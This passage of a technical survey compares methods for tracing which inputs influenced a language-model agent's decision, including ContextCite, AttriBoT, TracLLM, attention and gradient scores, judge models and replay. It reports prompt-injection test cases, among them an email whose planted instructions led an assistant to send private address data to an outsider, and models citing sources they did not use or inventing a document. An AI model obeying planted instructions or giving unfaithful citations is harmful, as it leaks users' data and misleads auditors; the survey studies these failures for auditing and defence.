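The linear model predicts that deleting N from the full context lowers the probability by 0.21, ten times the true figure. It must give N the same weight whether or not R is present, but N's effect depends on whether R is there because the two are redundant. Cohen-Wang and colleagues warned that the method might fail where many sources contain the same information. They suggest holding back a few runs to check the model's predictions, which would expose the problem here.

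### How well ContextCite works

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two measures. For the top-k log-probability drop, they deleted the k sources with the highest scores and recorded how far the log-probability of the answer fell. For the linear datamodeling score (LDS), they made new random deletions and added up the scores of the sources that remained after each one. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the answer, so a perfect score is 1.

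The ContextCite paper tested two small models of the time, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. Two datasets contained questions about encyclopaedia articles, and the third contained news summaries. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and several methods that don't delete anything, and more runs improved it further.

ContextCite also did well at finding commands planted in articles, ranking them first more than 95 per cent of the time. In one of the exceptions, researchers had added text to an article about Tupper Lake, New York, to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise it. The model refused, but ContextCite instead picked out a sentence about a war protester who had set himself on fire. The model refused to discuss the article even without the planted text, so the method had probably found the real cause.

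No later method beats ContextCite on every measure. When Trinh and colleagues compared four methods on three models and three datasets in 2026, ContextCite had the highest LDS in all nine combinations, with scores from 0.77 to 0.97. On both Qwen models, AttriBoT, a faster form of leave-one-out, found single sources whose removal did more damage. Trinh and colleagues caution that both results partly reflect how the measures work. LDS measures how well a method predicts the effects of random deletions, which ContextCite fits its model to do, and leave-one-out directly computes the drop after one deletion. When they scored the methods by whether the chosen passages were necessary and sufficient for a correct answer, TracLLM did best in seven of nine settings.

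Models trained to cite have also outscored ContextCite at producing citations. On a set of long-document questions, ContextCite's citations scored 64.3 out of 100 with 32 runs and 68.9 with 256. A model that Chuang and colleagues trained with their combined necessity and sufficiency score reached 79.1, although it started from a model already trained to cite, which scored 73.8. GPT-4o rated whether the cited text supported the statement, not whether it had influenced the model.

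### Making each run cheaper

Leave-one-out is slow with a large model and a long document because testing each sentence takes another pass over nearly the whole text. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) speeds it up in three ways that an analyst can combine.

The first is to reuse earlier computation. A language model processes text from left to right, so deleting the fiftieth sentence doesn't affect how it processes the first forty-nine. Software can store the intermediate results for those sentences and restart from the deletion. In theory this halves the work without changing the scores, though the measured speedup was about 1.6 times.

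The second is to use a smaller model from the same family in place of the one that wrote the answer. The large model's answer stays fixed, and the small model only estimates how the answer's probability changes when a source is removed. On questions that required combining several articles, the leave-one-out scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers. Even a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. An analyst who wants more certainty can use the small model to discard unlikely sources and then test the rest on the large one.

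The third is to delete whole paragraphs first and test single sentences only in the paragraphs that matter. For a document of ten paragraphs, the analyst might delete each paragraph in turn, keep the two with the largest scores, and run leave-one-out on their sentences.

Combining these methods made leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast. At that speed, attributing an answer took about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it. On the questions for which people had marked the important sentences, the speed-up lowered mean average precision by about 10 per cent. This metric measures how near the top of the ranking the marked sentences appear.

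AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out, so it has the same problem with redundancy, and its paragraph step can hide that problem. Liu and colleagues assume that the effect of deleting a paragraph is close to the sum of the effects of deleting each of its sentences, and the two had a correlation of 0.97 in their data. For R and N, the sum is 0.04 but the joint effect is 0.82. The high correlation suggests that sentences within a paragraph rarely repeated each other in those articles, which may not be true of an agent's memory. If R and N were in the same group, deleting the group would reveal their joint effect, but the next stage would again give each of them 0.02. An analyst should therefore keep the group scores as well as the final ones.

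### Searching in groups

TracLLM differs in that it can combine groups with Shapley values. The analyst chooses K, the number of passages to find, and the program splits the context into somewhat more than K groups. It scores each group, keeps the best K, cuts those in half and repeats until each remaining group is a single passage. The program never has more than 2K groups to compare, so it is practical to test them in combination.

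Wang and colleagues tested this on an attack. They took documents averaging about 11,000 words, inserted an instruction to give a wrong answer at five random places, and asked each method to name the five 100-word passages most responsible for the wrong answer. Precision is the share of the named passages that contained any of the instruction, and recall is the share of such passages that the method named. The model was Llama-3.1-8B:

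| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 |
| Keep one passage at a time | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 |
| ContextCite, 500 runs | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 |
| Shapley values, 5 random orders | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 |
| Shapley values, 20 random orders | 0.95 | 0.78 | 1,876 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 |

Leave-one-out fails badly here because the attack deliberately repeats its instruction, so removing one copy leaves four others. More surprisingly, keeping one passage at a time did as well as TracLLM in a hundredth of the time. It did as well because any single copy was enough to produce the wrong answer, and it was fast because a context of one passage is very short.

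That advantage disappears when passages work together. In another test, one planted passage stated a person's favourite phrase and a second contained an instruction to output it. Testing passages one by one found only 14 per cent of the planted passages, while TracLLM found 95 per cent. An investigator rarely knows which kind of case they have, so it makes sense to run the four-second test first, but not to rule out a passage because it scores low.

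Unlike the ordinary Shapley value, TracLLM averages only the largest fifth of a passage's gains across the random orders, on the grounds that the other orders mostly add noise. It also takes the highest score that any of several methods gives to a passage. In the refund case, N's largest gains all come from orders in which it arrives before R, so N would score 0.80, as would R. The two scores add up to 1.60, about twice the effect of removing both passages. The scores are useful for listing suspect passages, but the company shouldn't present them as shares of responsibility.

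Wang and colleagues prove that, if K is large enough and the program uses exact Shapley values, the search finds every responsible passage when any one of them is enough by itself or when the model needs all of them. The proof doesn't cover mixtures of the two, such as a refund that follows either from one note or from two other notes together.

### Cost as the number of sources grows

The number of runs grows at very different rates:

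| Method | Runs for n sources | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 11 | 101 | 1,001 |
| Keep one source at a time | n | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Leave-one-out by paragraph, then by sentence | about 0.3n | – | 32 | 302 |
| ContextCite | Fixed by the analyst | 32–256 | 32–256 | 32–256 |
| Remove every pair | n(n − 1) / 2 | 45 | 4,950 | 499,500 |
| Shapley values, 20 random orders | about 20n | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
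| TracLLM with Shapley values | grows with log n | up to 300 | up to 960 | up to 1,560 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | 1,024 | about 10³⁰ | about 10³⁰¹ |

The paragraph figures are calculated assuming ten sentences per paragraph, with a fifth of the paragraphs kept. The TracLLM figures are calculated assuming a search for five passages, with 20 random orders in each round. Caching and smaller models reduce the computation per run but not the number of runs.

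With ten sources, a company can calculate exact Shapley values for about the price of a thousand short answers, so it has little reason to approximate them. With the two inputs in the refund case, four runs cover every combination. With a few dozen sources, exact values are out of reach and even testing every pair becomes expensive. Searching in groups helps only from about that size. With ten sources, TracLLM's group search can need more runs than sampling the Shapley values directly.

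An analyst can also reduce the number of runs by using a separate model to estimate the effect of deletions. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) trains a model to put a value on any set of sentences, so scoring further combinations takes little compute. These scores are predictions, so an analyst who uses them to explain a particular decision needs to check some of them by deleting the text and rerunning the original model.

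### When the model already knows

Like exclusion, deletion can't remove what a model learned in training, and this knowledge acts as one more redundant source. Suppose training had led the refund agent to grant a refund with probability 0.85 even without R and N. Removing both inputs would then lower the probability by 0.07 instead of 0.82. This agent would probably have granted the refund anyway, but that wouldn't mean it had ignored the tracking record.

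Trinh and colleagues created this situation on purpose by training models on a set of cybersecurity documents. They then put passages from those documents in the context, mixed with passages from documents the models hadn't been trained on. After the training, the scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM shifted downwards, and the ranking of the passages changed considerably. The researchers also adapted each method to identify which passages contained knowledge already in the weights. The best adapted method was right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

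Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, changed the retrieved text instead of deleting it. They chose a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. An answer with the false value had come from the passages, and one with the original value had come from memory. Across six models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, 1.2 to 15.7 per cent of the answers came from memory. In the larger models, nearly all of these answers still included a citation.

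Removal tests could barely distinguish answers the model gave from memory from answers it took from the passages. Abbas and colleagues scored each method by how often it correctly ranked a random pair of answers, one of each kind. Guessing would score 0.5. Leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67, and ContextCite, which they ran on one model, scored 0.51. They explain that deleting a passage reduces support for every possible date at once, whereas a false date forces the model to choose between dates.

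A leftover copy of the original information can easily invalidate such a test. In their first attempt, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the passages but not the titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" could still reveal the original year. The model read the date from the title, and the test counted the answer as coming from memory. Once they changed the titles too and dropped the cases where the question contained the date, the measured rate of answers from memory fell by about half.

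## Inferring influence from the recorded run alone

A company that rents its model may be unable to run a removal test, because the provider withholds token probabilities or has withdrawn the model by the time anyone questions the refund. Record-based attribution needs no altered run, but some of its methods still need the model's weights:

| Signal | What the analyst reads | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
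| Attention | How much weight the model put on each input while writing the decision | The model's weights, and usually another pass over the unaltered record |
| Gradients | How much a tiny change in each input would shift the decision's probability | The model's weights, with one forward and one backward pass |
| Text similarity | How closely each input resembles the decision | The text |
| Citations | Which sources the model named | The text, if the model had instructions to cite |
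| Judge model | A second model's opinion of the transcript | The text and a capable second model |

### Attention

Nearly all language models contain hundreds of attention heads. For each token the model writes, every head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and passes on information from them in proportion to those weights. The simplest attention score for the note N is the average weight that all the heads gave it while the model wrote the refund.

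Averaging attention weights over all heads works for some models and fails badly for others. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) gave a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, a report of an American football game and asked for the length of one kicker's shortest field goal. One head concentrated on the three distances in the report, while two others concentrated on text that seemed unrelated to the question. The average over all heads was highest for a seemingly arbitrary token. Earlier researchers had also found that they could often change attention weights without changing a model's output much. A large weight shows that a head drew on a token, but later parts of the model may not use the head's output.

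Attention weights can also be hard to obtain. Software that runs large models quickly often doesn't store them, so an analyst has to run the recorded text through the model again. A provider that withholds token probabilities is also unlikely to release attention weights.

### Learning from removal tests which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang and colleagues improved on the average with a method called AT2, which learns how far to rely on each head. They took 2,000 training examples, deleted random parts of each context 32 times, and recorded how probable the model's original answer remained. AT2 then gives each head a coefficient, and adjusts the coefficients until the scores predict the results of the deletions as well as possible. The score of a source s is

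score(s) = θ₁A₁(s) + θ₂A₂(s) + … + θₕAₕ(s)

where h is the number of heads, A₁(s) is the weight that the first head gave to s while the model wrote the answer, and θ₁ is that head's coefficient.

Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes through the model and has to be done once per model. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single pass. ContextCite needs at least 32 passes per answer, so AT2 saves computation after about 2,000 answers. AT2 therefore suits a company that checks every refund, but not one investigating a single complaint.

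On three models with at most eight billion parameters, AT2 did about as well as ContextCite did with many deletions, and it consistently beat average attention and gradients. Training AT2 on a general collection of instructions worked nearly as well as training it on examples from the task itself.

AT2 doesn't alter any input when an analyst uses it, but it was trained on removal tests to predict the quantity that ContextCite measures. If the two methods agree about a refund, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods. AT2 also gives each source a single score, so it has the same trouble as ContextCite with redundant inputs such as R and N.

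Short decisions may be particularly hard for attention methods. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) tested whether AT2 and two similar methods could find the passages needed to answer a question. The methods did well when the answer repeated words from the passage. They did worse when the answer was only "yes" or "no", and on early passages in a chain of reasoning, which lead to the answer without containing it. An agent's decision to grant a refund resembles these harder cases because it need not repeat anything from N.

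Buchmann and Gurevych found that when a model reasoned in writing before answering, attention methods identified the right passages more often if the calculation excluded that reasoning. This is probably because the answer draws on the reasoning, which had already drawn on the passages. If the refund agent had written that a quick refund would settle the matter, attention might lead an analyst to that sentence instead of to N. AT2 can score such sentences as sources, but the analyst would then need to trace where they came from.

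### Gradients

A model represents each input token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The gradient shows how fast the log-probability of the recorded action would change if those numbers changed slightly. A common score adds up the absolute values of the gradient for a token i with embedding eᵢ:

gᵢ = ‖ ∂ log p(a | C) / ∂eᵢ ‖₁

One backward pass gives this score for every token in the context, however many sources there are. It takes more time and memory than a forward pass and, like attention, requires the model's weights.

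A gradient measures the effect of a very small change to an input, while a company usually wants to know what would have happened without the input. The refund case shows one way a gradient can mislead. Suppose the probability of a refund fell in a straight line as N was gradually faded out. The slope would be 0.02 with R present and 0.80 without it. Because R was present in the agent's run, the gradient would be 0.02, which makes N look unimportant, just as leave-one-out does. In a real model the probability may not fall in a straight line, in which case the gradient could differ from the effect of removal even for a source with no substitute.

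The score also loses the direction of the effect because it adds up absolute values. A note that pushed the agent towards a refund could get the same score as one that pushed it away. The tokens with the largest gradients may be punctuation or formatting, which affect how the model processes the rest of the input but explain little about the decision.

### Text similarity

An analyst who has only the text of a run can compare each input with the decision, either by counting shared words or by comparing sentence embeddings from a small model. This is fast and works for any agent.

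Embedding similarity is a poor way to find even the sentences that support an answer. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (Radevski, Gashteovski et al., 2025) compared an embedding model, E5, with language models that read the text. It scored each method with F1, which is high only if a method finds most of the supporting sentences and few others. On questions about a single passage, E5 scored 51 out of 100 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 96. On questions that required two articles, they scored 19 and 53. A one-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained for the task scored 96 on the single-passage questions and 78 on the two-article questions.

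Buchmann and Gurevych found that how well counting shared words works depends on how the answer is phrased. A standard word-matching program found 98.5 per cent of the supporting documents when the answer copied words from them, and 68.3 per cent when the answer was "yes" or "no". The program had the advantage of searching with both the question and the correct answer.

Similarity wouldn't measure influence even with better matching. In the refund case, "refund" appears in the action and in N but perhaps not in the tracking record R, so N would probably rank first. A note saying that refunds earn low ratings would rank about as high. Two passages that state the same fact get nearly the same score, whichever one the model used.

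Well-chosen highlighted passages can still help people check an answer. In a study by Radevski and colleagues, 12 people judged whether answers agreed with a text. They were right 84 per cent of the time without highlights, 86 per cent with highlights from the trained model, and 77 per cent with highlights from an untrained model of the same size. With so few people, the differences may be due to chance, but they are a reason not to assume that plausible highlights are harmless.

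### The model's own citations

Many systems instruct the model to cite its sources. These citations are available without extra computation and appear to show where a statement came from.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) separates two standards for a citation. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. It is faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. Suppose a model answers from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a retrieved document that supports the answer. The citation is correct but not faithful, and a reader can't tell it from a faithful one. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation.

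They tested for it in Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer, Cohere, had trained to answer with citations. The model answered real search questions from five Wikipedia passages each. Wallat and colleagues then took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, such as "Carl Weathers" in an answer about who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, and added it to the end of a document that didn't contain the fact. In one case the document was a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. They asked the question again and checked whether the model now cited that document for the same phrase:

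| Document that received the phrase | Answers that repeated the phrase | Answers that cited the document | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One retrieved for an unrelated question | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| One the model had rated relevant but not cited | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| One the model had cited for something else | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The planted phrase might itself have told the model the answer, so Wallat and colleagues also ran the model with the planted document alone. It produced the phrase again in 14 to 21 per cent of cases, compared with 30 to 43 per cent when given documents it had originally cited. They had expected the rate with the planted document alone to be close to zero, but they still conclude that most of the planted documents didn't contain the claim.

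Wallat and colleagues report that up to 57 per cent of citations lack faithfulness, but that figure is a share of planted documents, not of the citations the model normally gives. In the *Rocky* example, the model cited the Nixon passage alongside two original sources, and those sources may well have influenced it. The experiment shows that Command-R+ often attached a citation because the words matched. It doesn't show that the answer came from memory, which Abbas and colleagues tested by putting false dates into the passages. Wallat and colleagues also tested only one model, and had to assume that adding an irrelevant phrase doesn't change how the model reaches its answer.

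Citations can also be missing. Buchmann and Gurevych distinguish response failure, where the answer is wrong and no document could support it, from citation failure, where the answer is right but the citations leave out part of the evidence. In their example, a user asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document says that Kinshasa is the capital, and another gives the date of a coup in Kinshasa. If a model gives the right date but doesn't cite the first document, that is a citation failure. Earlier tests didn't separate the two kinds of failure, so a model could get a low citation score just because it couldn't answer the questions.

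Buchmann and Gurevych measured how much of the needed evidence 18 models cited when they answered correctly. When one document was enough, every model with at least three billion parameters cited it more than 95 per cent of the time. When a question required two to four documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cited 87 per cent of the required documents and Llama-3.3-70B cited 49 per cent. Most models cited the document that contained the answer and left out the earlier ones that had led to it.

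An auditor therefore can't rule out N's influence just because the agent didn't cite it. A complete set of citations wouldn't settle whether N played a part either, since Buchmann and Gurevych test only whether the cited documents support the answer, and the model that knew about Berlin would pass that test.

### Judge models that read the whole run

A judge model reads the transcript and assesses it. It needs no access to the agent's model and, unlike similarity scores, can follow an argument across many steps. Most tests of judges require the judge to identify which step went wrong in a failed run.

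The early results were poor. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The paper defined the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent 84 hours in total reading the logs to find these errors, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels.

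Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time, or repeatedly choose which half to search. Reading the whole log was best for naming the responsible agent, with 53.5 per cent accuracy. Reading step by step was best for finding the exact step, but succeeded only 14.2 per cent of the time. On logs of at most ten steps, all three approaches did worse than a random guess unless GPT-4o knew the correct answer to the task. On logs of more than about 90 steps, they almost never found the right step.

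Newer judges do much better. In June 2026, *FALAT* reported that Claude Sonnet 4 found the exact step in 38.8 per cent of the Who&When failures from automatically designed systems and 18.9 per cent of the failures from a hand-built system. A method that searched along the dependencies between steps raised these figures to 46.0 and 29.1 per cent.

By October 2026, judges were finding the right step slightly more than half the time in newer tests. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, gave three judges 311 failed runs of a text-game agent, each with 30 steps and one planted error. GPT-4.1 found the error in 58.8 per cent of the runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2 per cent and o3 in 56.3 per cent. On 55 failures that agents produced themselves, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored 54.5 per cent. GPT-4.1 and o3 were more than a year old by then, so the newest models may do better.

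The game runs come from Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When with 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), each was made by planting an error in a successful run, and was kept only if the run then failed. The labels are better than those in Who&When because the altered runs were actually carried out.

However, the planted errors are easy to recognise by other means. Xu and Gao trained a simple program on word counts and gave it the reasoning from only one step at a time. It found the error in all 311 game runs and in 95 per cent of the runs from another agent. It couldn't have compared a step with earlier ones, as a person would to discover, for example, that the agent claims to have found a book when it hasn't. In the game runs, the agent's written reasoning also stopped after the planted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7 per cent of the time.

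Judges trained on these labels learned the shortcut. Two small models scored between 99.7 and 100 per cent after training. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, accuracy fell by 98 or 99 points for the smaller model and by 31 to 36 points for the larger. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most 9 points. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs in Who&When Pro because attribution on them is "nearly saturated". The high scores may therefore be weak evidence of how well a judge would do on a real failure. On the 55 natural failures, a word-counting program was right only 20 per cent of the time.

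*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) adds that judges are expensive and can be unreliable over long runs. A company asking about its refund also faces a more basic difficulty, because the run didn't fail. The company wants to know what led to a decision that may have been good, rather than which step was a mistake.

### Asking about one part of an action

In *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) introduced A3Bench, a test for tracing an agent's actions to their origins. They point out that one action can have several origins. When an airline's AI agent cancels a booking, the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why it cancelled, while an earlier message supplied the booking number. A single ranking of important inputs mixes these origins together, so A3Bench pairs each action with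 a question about it.

It has 1,396 questions, divided almost equally among four types: which policy an action rests on, where a value in a tool call came from, how an earlier failure led to the action, and what led to an unsafe action. The runs come from simulated customer service and simulated attacks on agents. For each question, labels mark one step as the source and others as the steps that carried the information forward. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 drafted the labels and people checked them.

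Liu and colleagues also propose a method that needs only the text of the run and a small open model as a stand-in for the one that acted. It combines a gradient with text similarity:

1. Write an alternative to the recorded action, using a template for the type of question. If the question is where the amount of a refund came from, the alternative is to act without committing to that amount.
2. Show the stand-in model the recorded history, followed by a choice between the two actions, labelled A and B. Measure its preference for the recorded action as M₁, the difference between the scores it gives to the two labels.
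3. Swap the labels, measure the preference again as M₂, and take the average, J = (M₁ + M₂) / 2. This reduces the effect of any liking for one label.
4. Compute the gradient of J for every token in the history, and add up its absolute values to get the token's sensitivity gᵢ.
5. Multiply each sensitivity by exp(rᵢ/τ), where rᵢ is the similarity between the token and the question, and τ is a constant that controls how much similarity counts.
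6. Add up the results within each step of the run, divide by the square root of the number of tokens, and rank the steps.

The contrast in the first step directs the gradient towards the part of the action that the question is about. In a check on 40 runs, Liu and colleagues kept the action fixed and changed the question. They scored the rankings by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which averages 1 for a correct source in first place, 1/2 for second, and so on. The MRR was 0.67 with the original question, 0.51 with a vague one, and 0.36 with a question about something else.

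The method takes two forward passes and one backward pass. ContextCite took 64 forward passes on the same runs, and leave-one-out took 41 on average, as did the approach of Qian and colleagues, which reveals the run one step at a time. Liu and colleagues tried all four methods on three stand-in models, using 1,041 questions about actions by GPT-4.1:

| Stand-in model | Method | Source ranked first | Source in top five | MRR | Seconds per question |
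|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | ContextCite | 42.4% | 64.5% | 0.54 | 9.9 |
| | Leave-one-out | **45.2%** | 67.9% | 0.56 | 9.6 |
| | One step at a time | 25.9% | 61.5% | 0.44 | 6.1 |
| | Gradient contrast | 37.8% | **83.8%** | **0.57** | **2.1** |
| Granite 3.3-2B | ContextCite | 37.6% | 59.4% | 0.49 | 16.0 |
| | Leave-one-out | 32.5% | 56.5% | 0.45 | 12.9 |
| | One step at a time | 0.1% | 48.5% | 0.23 | 7.1 |
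| | Gradient contrast | **57.3%** | **86.9%** | **0.69** | **2.8** |
| SmolLM3-3B | ContextCite | 36.9% | 60.9% | 0.50 | 11.2 |
| | Leave-one-out | 34.3% | 56.7% | 0.46 | 11.1 |
| | One step at a time | 6.5% | 59.1% | 0.31 | 6.3 |
| | Gradient contrast | **53.5%** | **81.0%** | **0.67** | **2.4** |

The gradient method is always the fastest and the most likely to rank the source among its top five steps, so it is the better choice for an analyst who will read five. With Qwen3.5-2B, however, leave-one-out ranks the source first more often, which makes it better for an analyst who plans to read only one step.

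To get a single answer, Liu and colleagues ran the gradient method on all three stand-ins. They accepted a source if all three agreed on it, and otherwise had a fourth small model choose among the leading candidates. This system identified the right source for 64.5 per cent of the questions (95 per cent confidence interval 61 to 68). The best judge they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the whole run and identified the right source for 60.4 per cent (57 to 64), so the two intervals overlap.

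The averages hide large differences between types of question:

| Question | Three stand-ins | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy the action rests on | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| How an earlier failure led to it | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Where a value came from | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| What led to an unsafe action | 94.8% | 98.8% |

The stand-ins often chose a later step that repeated a value instead of the one that introduced it. In one run, an agent found a customer's postcode in an old order and used it to update a pending order, then the customer's account. When asked where the account's postcode came from, the system pointed to the pending order, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly pointed to the old one. An auditor could reasonably use the stand-ins for questions about policy and a judge for questions about where a value came from.

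The ranking of the stand-ins and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also depends on which questions are included. Reviewers flagged 17.6 per cent of all labels because another source was plausible. Without those questions, the stand-ins still led overall, by 70.4 to 67.9 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 led by 66.4 to 65.0 per cent when each type of question had equal weight.

The comparison is a seriously limited test of removal because ContextCite and leave-one-out ran on models with two or three billion parameters, not on GPT-4.1, which had chosen the actions. Their scores show which deletions would have affected those smaller models. The removal methods also did not take the question as input, so their ranking was the same whether the question concerned the policy or the booking number. Removal tests on GPT-4.1 might do better or worse.

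These scores measure agreement with labels that, as Liu and colleagues say, mark where information visibly came from and how it moved through the run, not what caused the model to act. If a label named N as the source of the refund, leave-one-out would score worse for ranking N low, even though removing N changes the probability by only 0.02. In a separate test with an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, as the agent, some smaller stand-ins ranked the labelled sources higher than Qwen3.5-9B itself did, although they were much worse at reproducing its actions. Liu and colleagues take this as support for using stand-ins. It also suggests that a method can score well on A3Bench by interpreting the text of a run, without detecting what influenced the model that produced it.

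## Following influence through an agent's many steps

An input can influence an agent's decision directly, when the model reads it while deciding, or indirectly, by changing what the agent does beforehand. If the note N leads the refund agent to skip the refund policy, N has shaped the decision even if the model ignores the note at the final step.

*Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) gives an example of a search agent that had to name the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The first useful passage identified Linda Lingle as the governor but didn't mention her party. The agent searched for her name and found the party in another passage. The first passage alone wasn't enough to answer the question, but without it the agent wouldn't have had her name to search for.

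Mukhopadhyay and colleagues measured how common this is using 1,000 questions that required facts from more than one Wikipedia article. They deleted one document at a time from what the agent had read and let it continue from there, which gave 23,322 comparisons. Their score combined changes in the final answer, the next search and the number of turns. By this score, about 37 per cent of the documents had helped the agent. Nearly all of these did not help a separate model that saw only the question and that one document.

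The result is less striking than it looks. Only 3 per cent of the documents helped the separate model, so almost any document that helped the agent would have been one that did not help the separate model. Some of the apparent help may also be noise. The agent always chose its most probable token, which limits random variation, but even an irrelevant deletion can change a close choice between tokens and alter the rest of the run. On average, the final answers were very slightly better after a deletion.

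The evidence about how documents influence the search is stronger. Names that were more common in the relevant documents appeared in the agent's next query 6.1 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent for names found only in irrelevant ones.

### Revealing the history one component at a time

The cheapest way to trace a decision through a long run is to keep the recorded action fixed and vary the history before it. Qian and colleagues split the history into components C₁, C₂ and so on, reveal them to the model in their original order, and compute after each one how probable the recorded action *a* has become:

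ψᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ)

gᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁

They call gᵢ the temporal gain of component i. It is large if the component made the recorded action much more probable when it first appeared. In the refund case, the agent looked up the order before it searched its memory, so the gains are:

| Revealed so far | Probability of a refund | Temporal gain |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and the customer's question | 0.10 | – |
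| The above and R | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| The above and N | 0.92 | 0.02 |

Temporal gain scores the inputs only in the order in which the agent met them. If the agent had searched its memory first, N would have scored 2.20 and R 0.02, although the final decision would have been based on the same two inputs. Leave-one-out gives each of them 0.02. The Shapley value, calculated from log-probabilities, averages the two orders and gives each 1.11.

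Using that order is defensible because R had already made a refund very likely by the time N arrived. But the agent didn't have to decide before N arrived, and it had read both when it did. A company that reports a gain of 0.02 for N should therefore also state that N came second.

As with attention scores, the highest gain can go to a sentence the agent wrote after reading N instead of to N itself. In the 1,351 runs that Chen and colleagues labelled, the main cause came on average two to four components before the action, and in one case 23 before it, so such a sentence could often come between the cause and the action.

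After finding the components with the largest gains, Qian and colleagues score each sentence inside them by adding a necessity score, Drop, and a sufficiency score, Hold. Chuang and colleagues use the same two tests for citations, but Qian and colleagues use only the context up to the chosen component. This matters when inputs are redundant. Suppose N is a single sentence and the agent read it before R. Deleting N from the history that ends with N lowers the probability of a refund from 0.90 to 0.10, so Drop is 2.20. Deleting N from the full history at the time of the decision, which includes R, lowers the probability by only 0.02.

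### Eight test cases

Qian and colleagues tried the method on eight runs by Llama-3.1-70B. They designed seven of the scenarios and took the eighth from GAIA, a public test of AI assistants. Their refund example illustrates the idea but isn't one of the eight.

| What the agent did | Component with the highest score |
|---|---|
| A financial assistant told to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair | The user's report that an expensive laptop had paid for itself |
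| A delivery agent moved a drop-off from the front door to the garage | A memory lookup showing heavy rain and high risk |
| A fitness coach recommended gentle exercises | The coach's own earlier reply to news of a knee injury |
| A personal assistant sent private address data to an outsider | An email containing planted instructions |
| An assistant answered two questions about a memo | The user's request, with the memo also scoring high |
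| A search agent wrongly answered "Belarus" | The first search results, which included an entry labelled "Belarusian" |
| A research assistant failed to find a report and invented a training manual based on it | The user's request, which described the report |
| An agent added up the cost of a purchase list | The file containing the list |

The results are plausible, but nobody knows what influenced the model in these runs. The fitness case shows the problem of intermediate steps. The coach's reply got the highest score, but the information about the injury came from the user.

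To put numbers on the sentence scores, Qian and colleagues asked five people to mark the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and kept only those that all five had marked. They then checked how often each method put a marked sentence at or near the top:

| Method | Marked sentence ranked first | Marked sentence in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Drop plus Hold | 94% | 100% |
| Leave-one-out | 81% | 94% |
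| ContextCite | 81% | 94% |

A gradient method ran out of memory on the long cases, so its scores aren't comparable. The scores in the table are all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests the test covered 16 components and the winner's lead comes from two of them. The test covered only the sentence scores, not the temporal gains, and it measured agreement with human expectations rather than influence on Llama.

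### Letting the agent act again

Scoring a fixed action can't show what the agent would have done instead. If N led the agent to skip the refund policy, the policy is missing from every context the analyst scores, with or without N. To detect that influence, the analyst has to change the run at the point where N appeared and let the agent continue.

Causal Agent Replay, the program that Shah built for this purpose, offers five interventions. Each answers a different question about the refund:

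| Intervention | Question |
|---|---|
| Resample an action | Would the agent have made the same choice again in the same position? |
| Force an action | What if the agent had opened the refund policy first? |
| Replace a tool result | What if the memory search had returned a different note? |
| Edit the history | What if the customer hadn't mentioned a delay? |
| Switch the model | Would another model have granted the refund from here? |

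Shah's method for finding the step that caused an outcome relies on resampling:

1. Keep everything before the chosen step as recorded.
2. Draw the action at that step again from the same model.
3. Let the agent decide every later step anew, until the run ends.
4. Repeat this many times and count how often the outcome occurs.
5. Compare that share with the recorded outcome, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.

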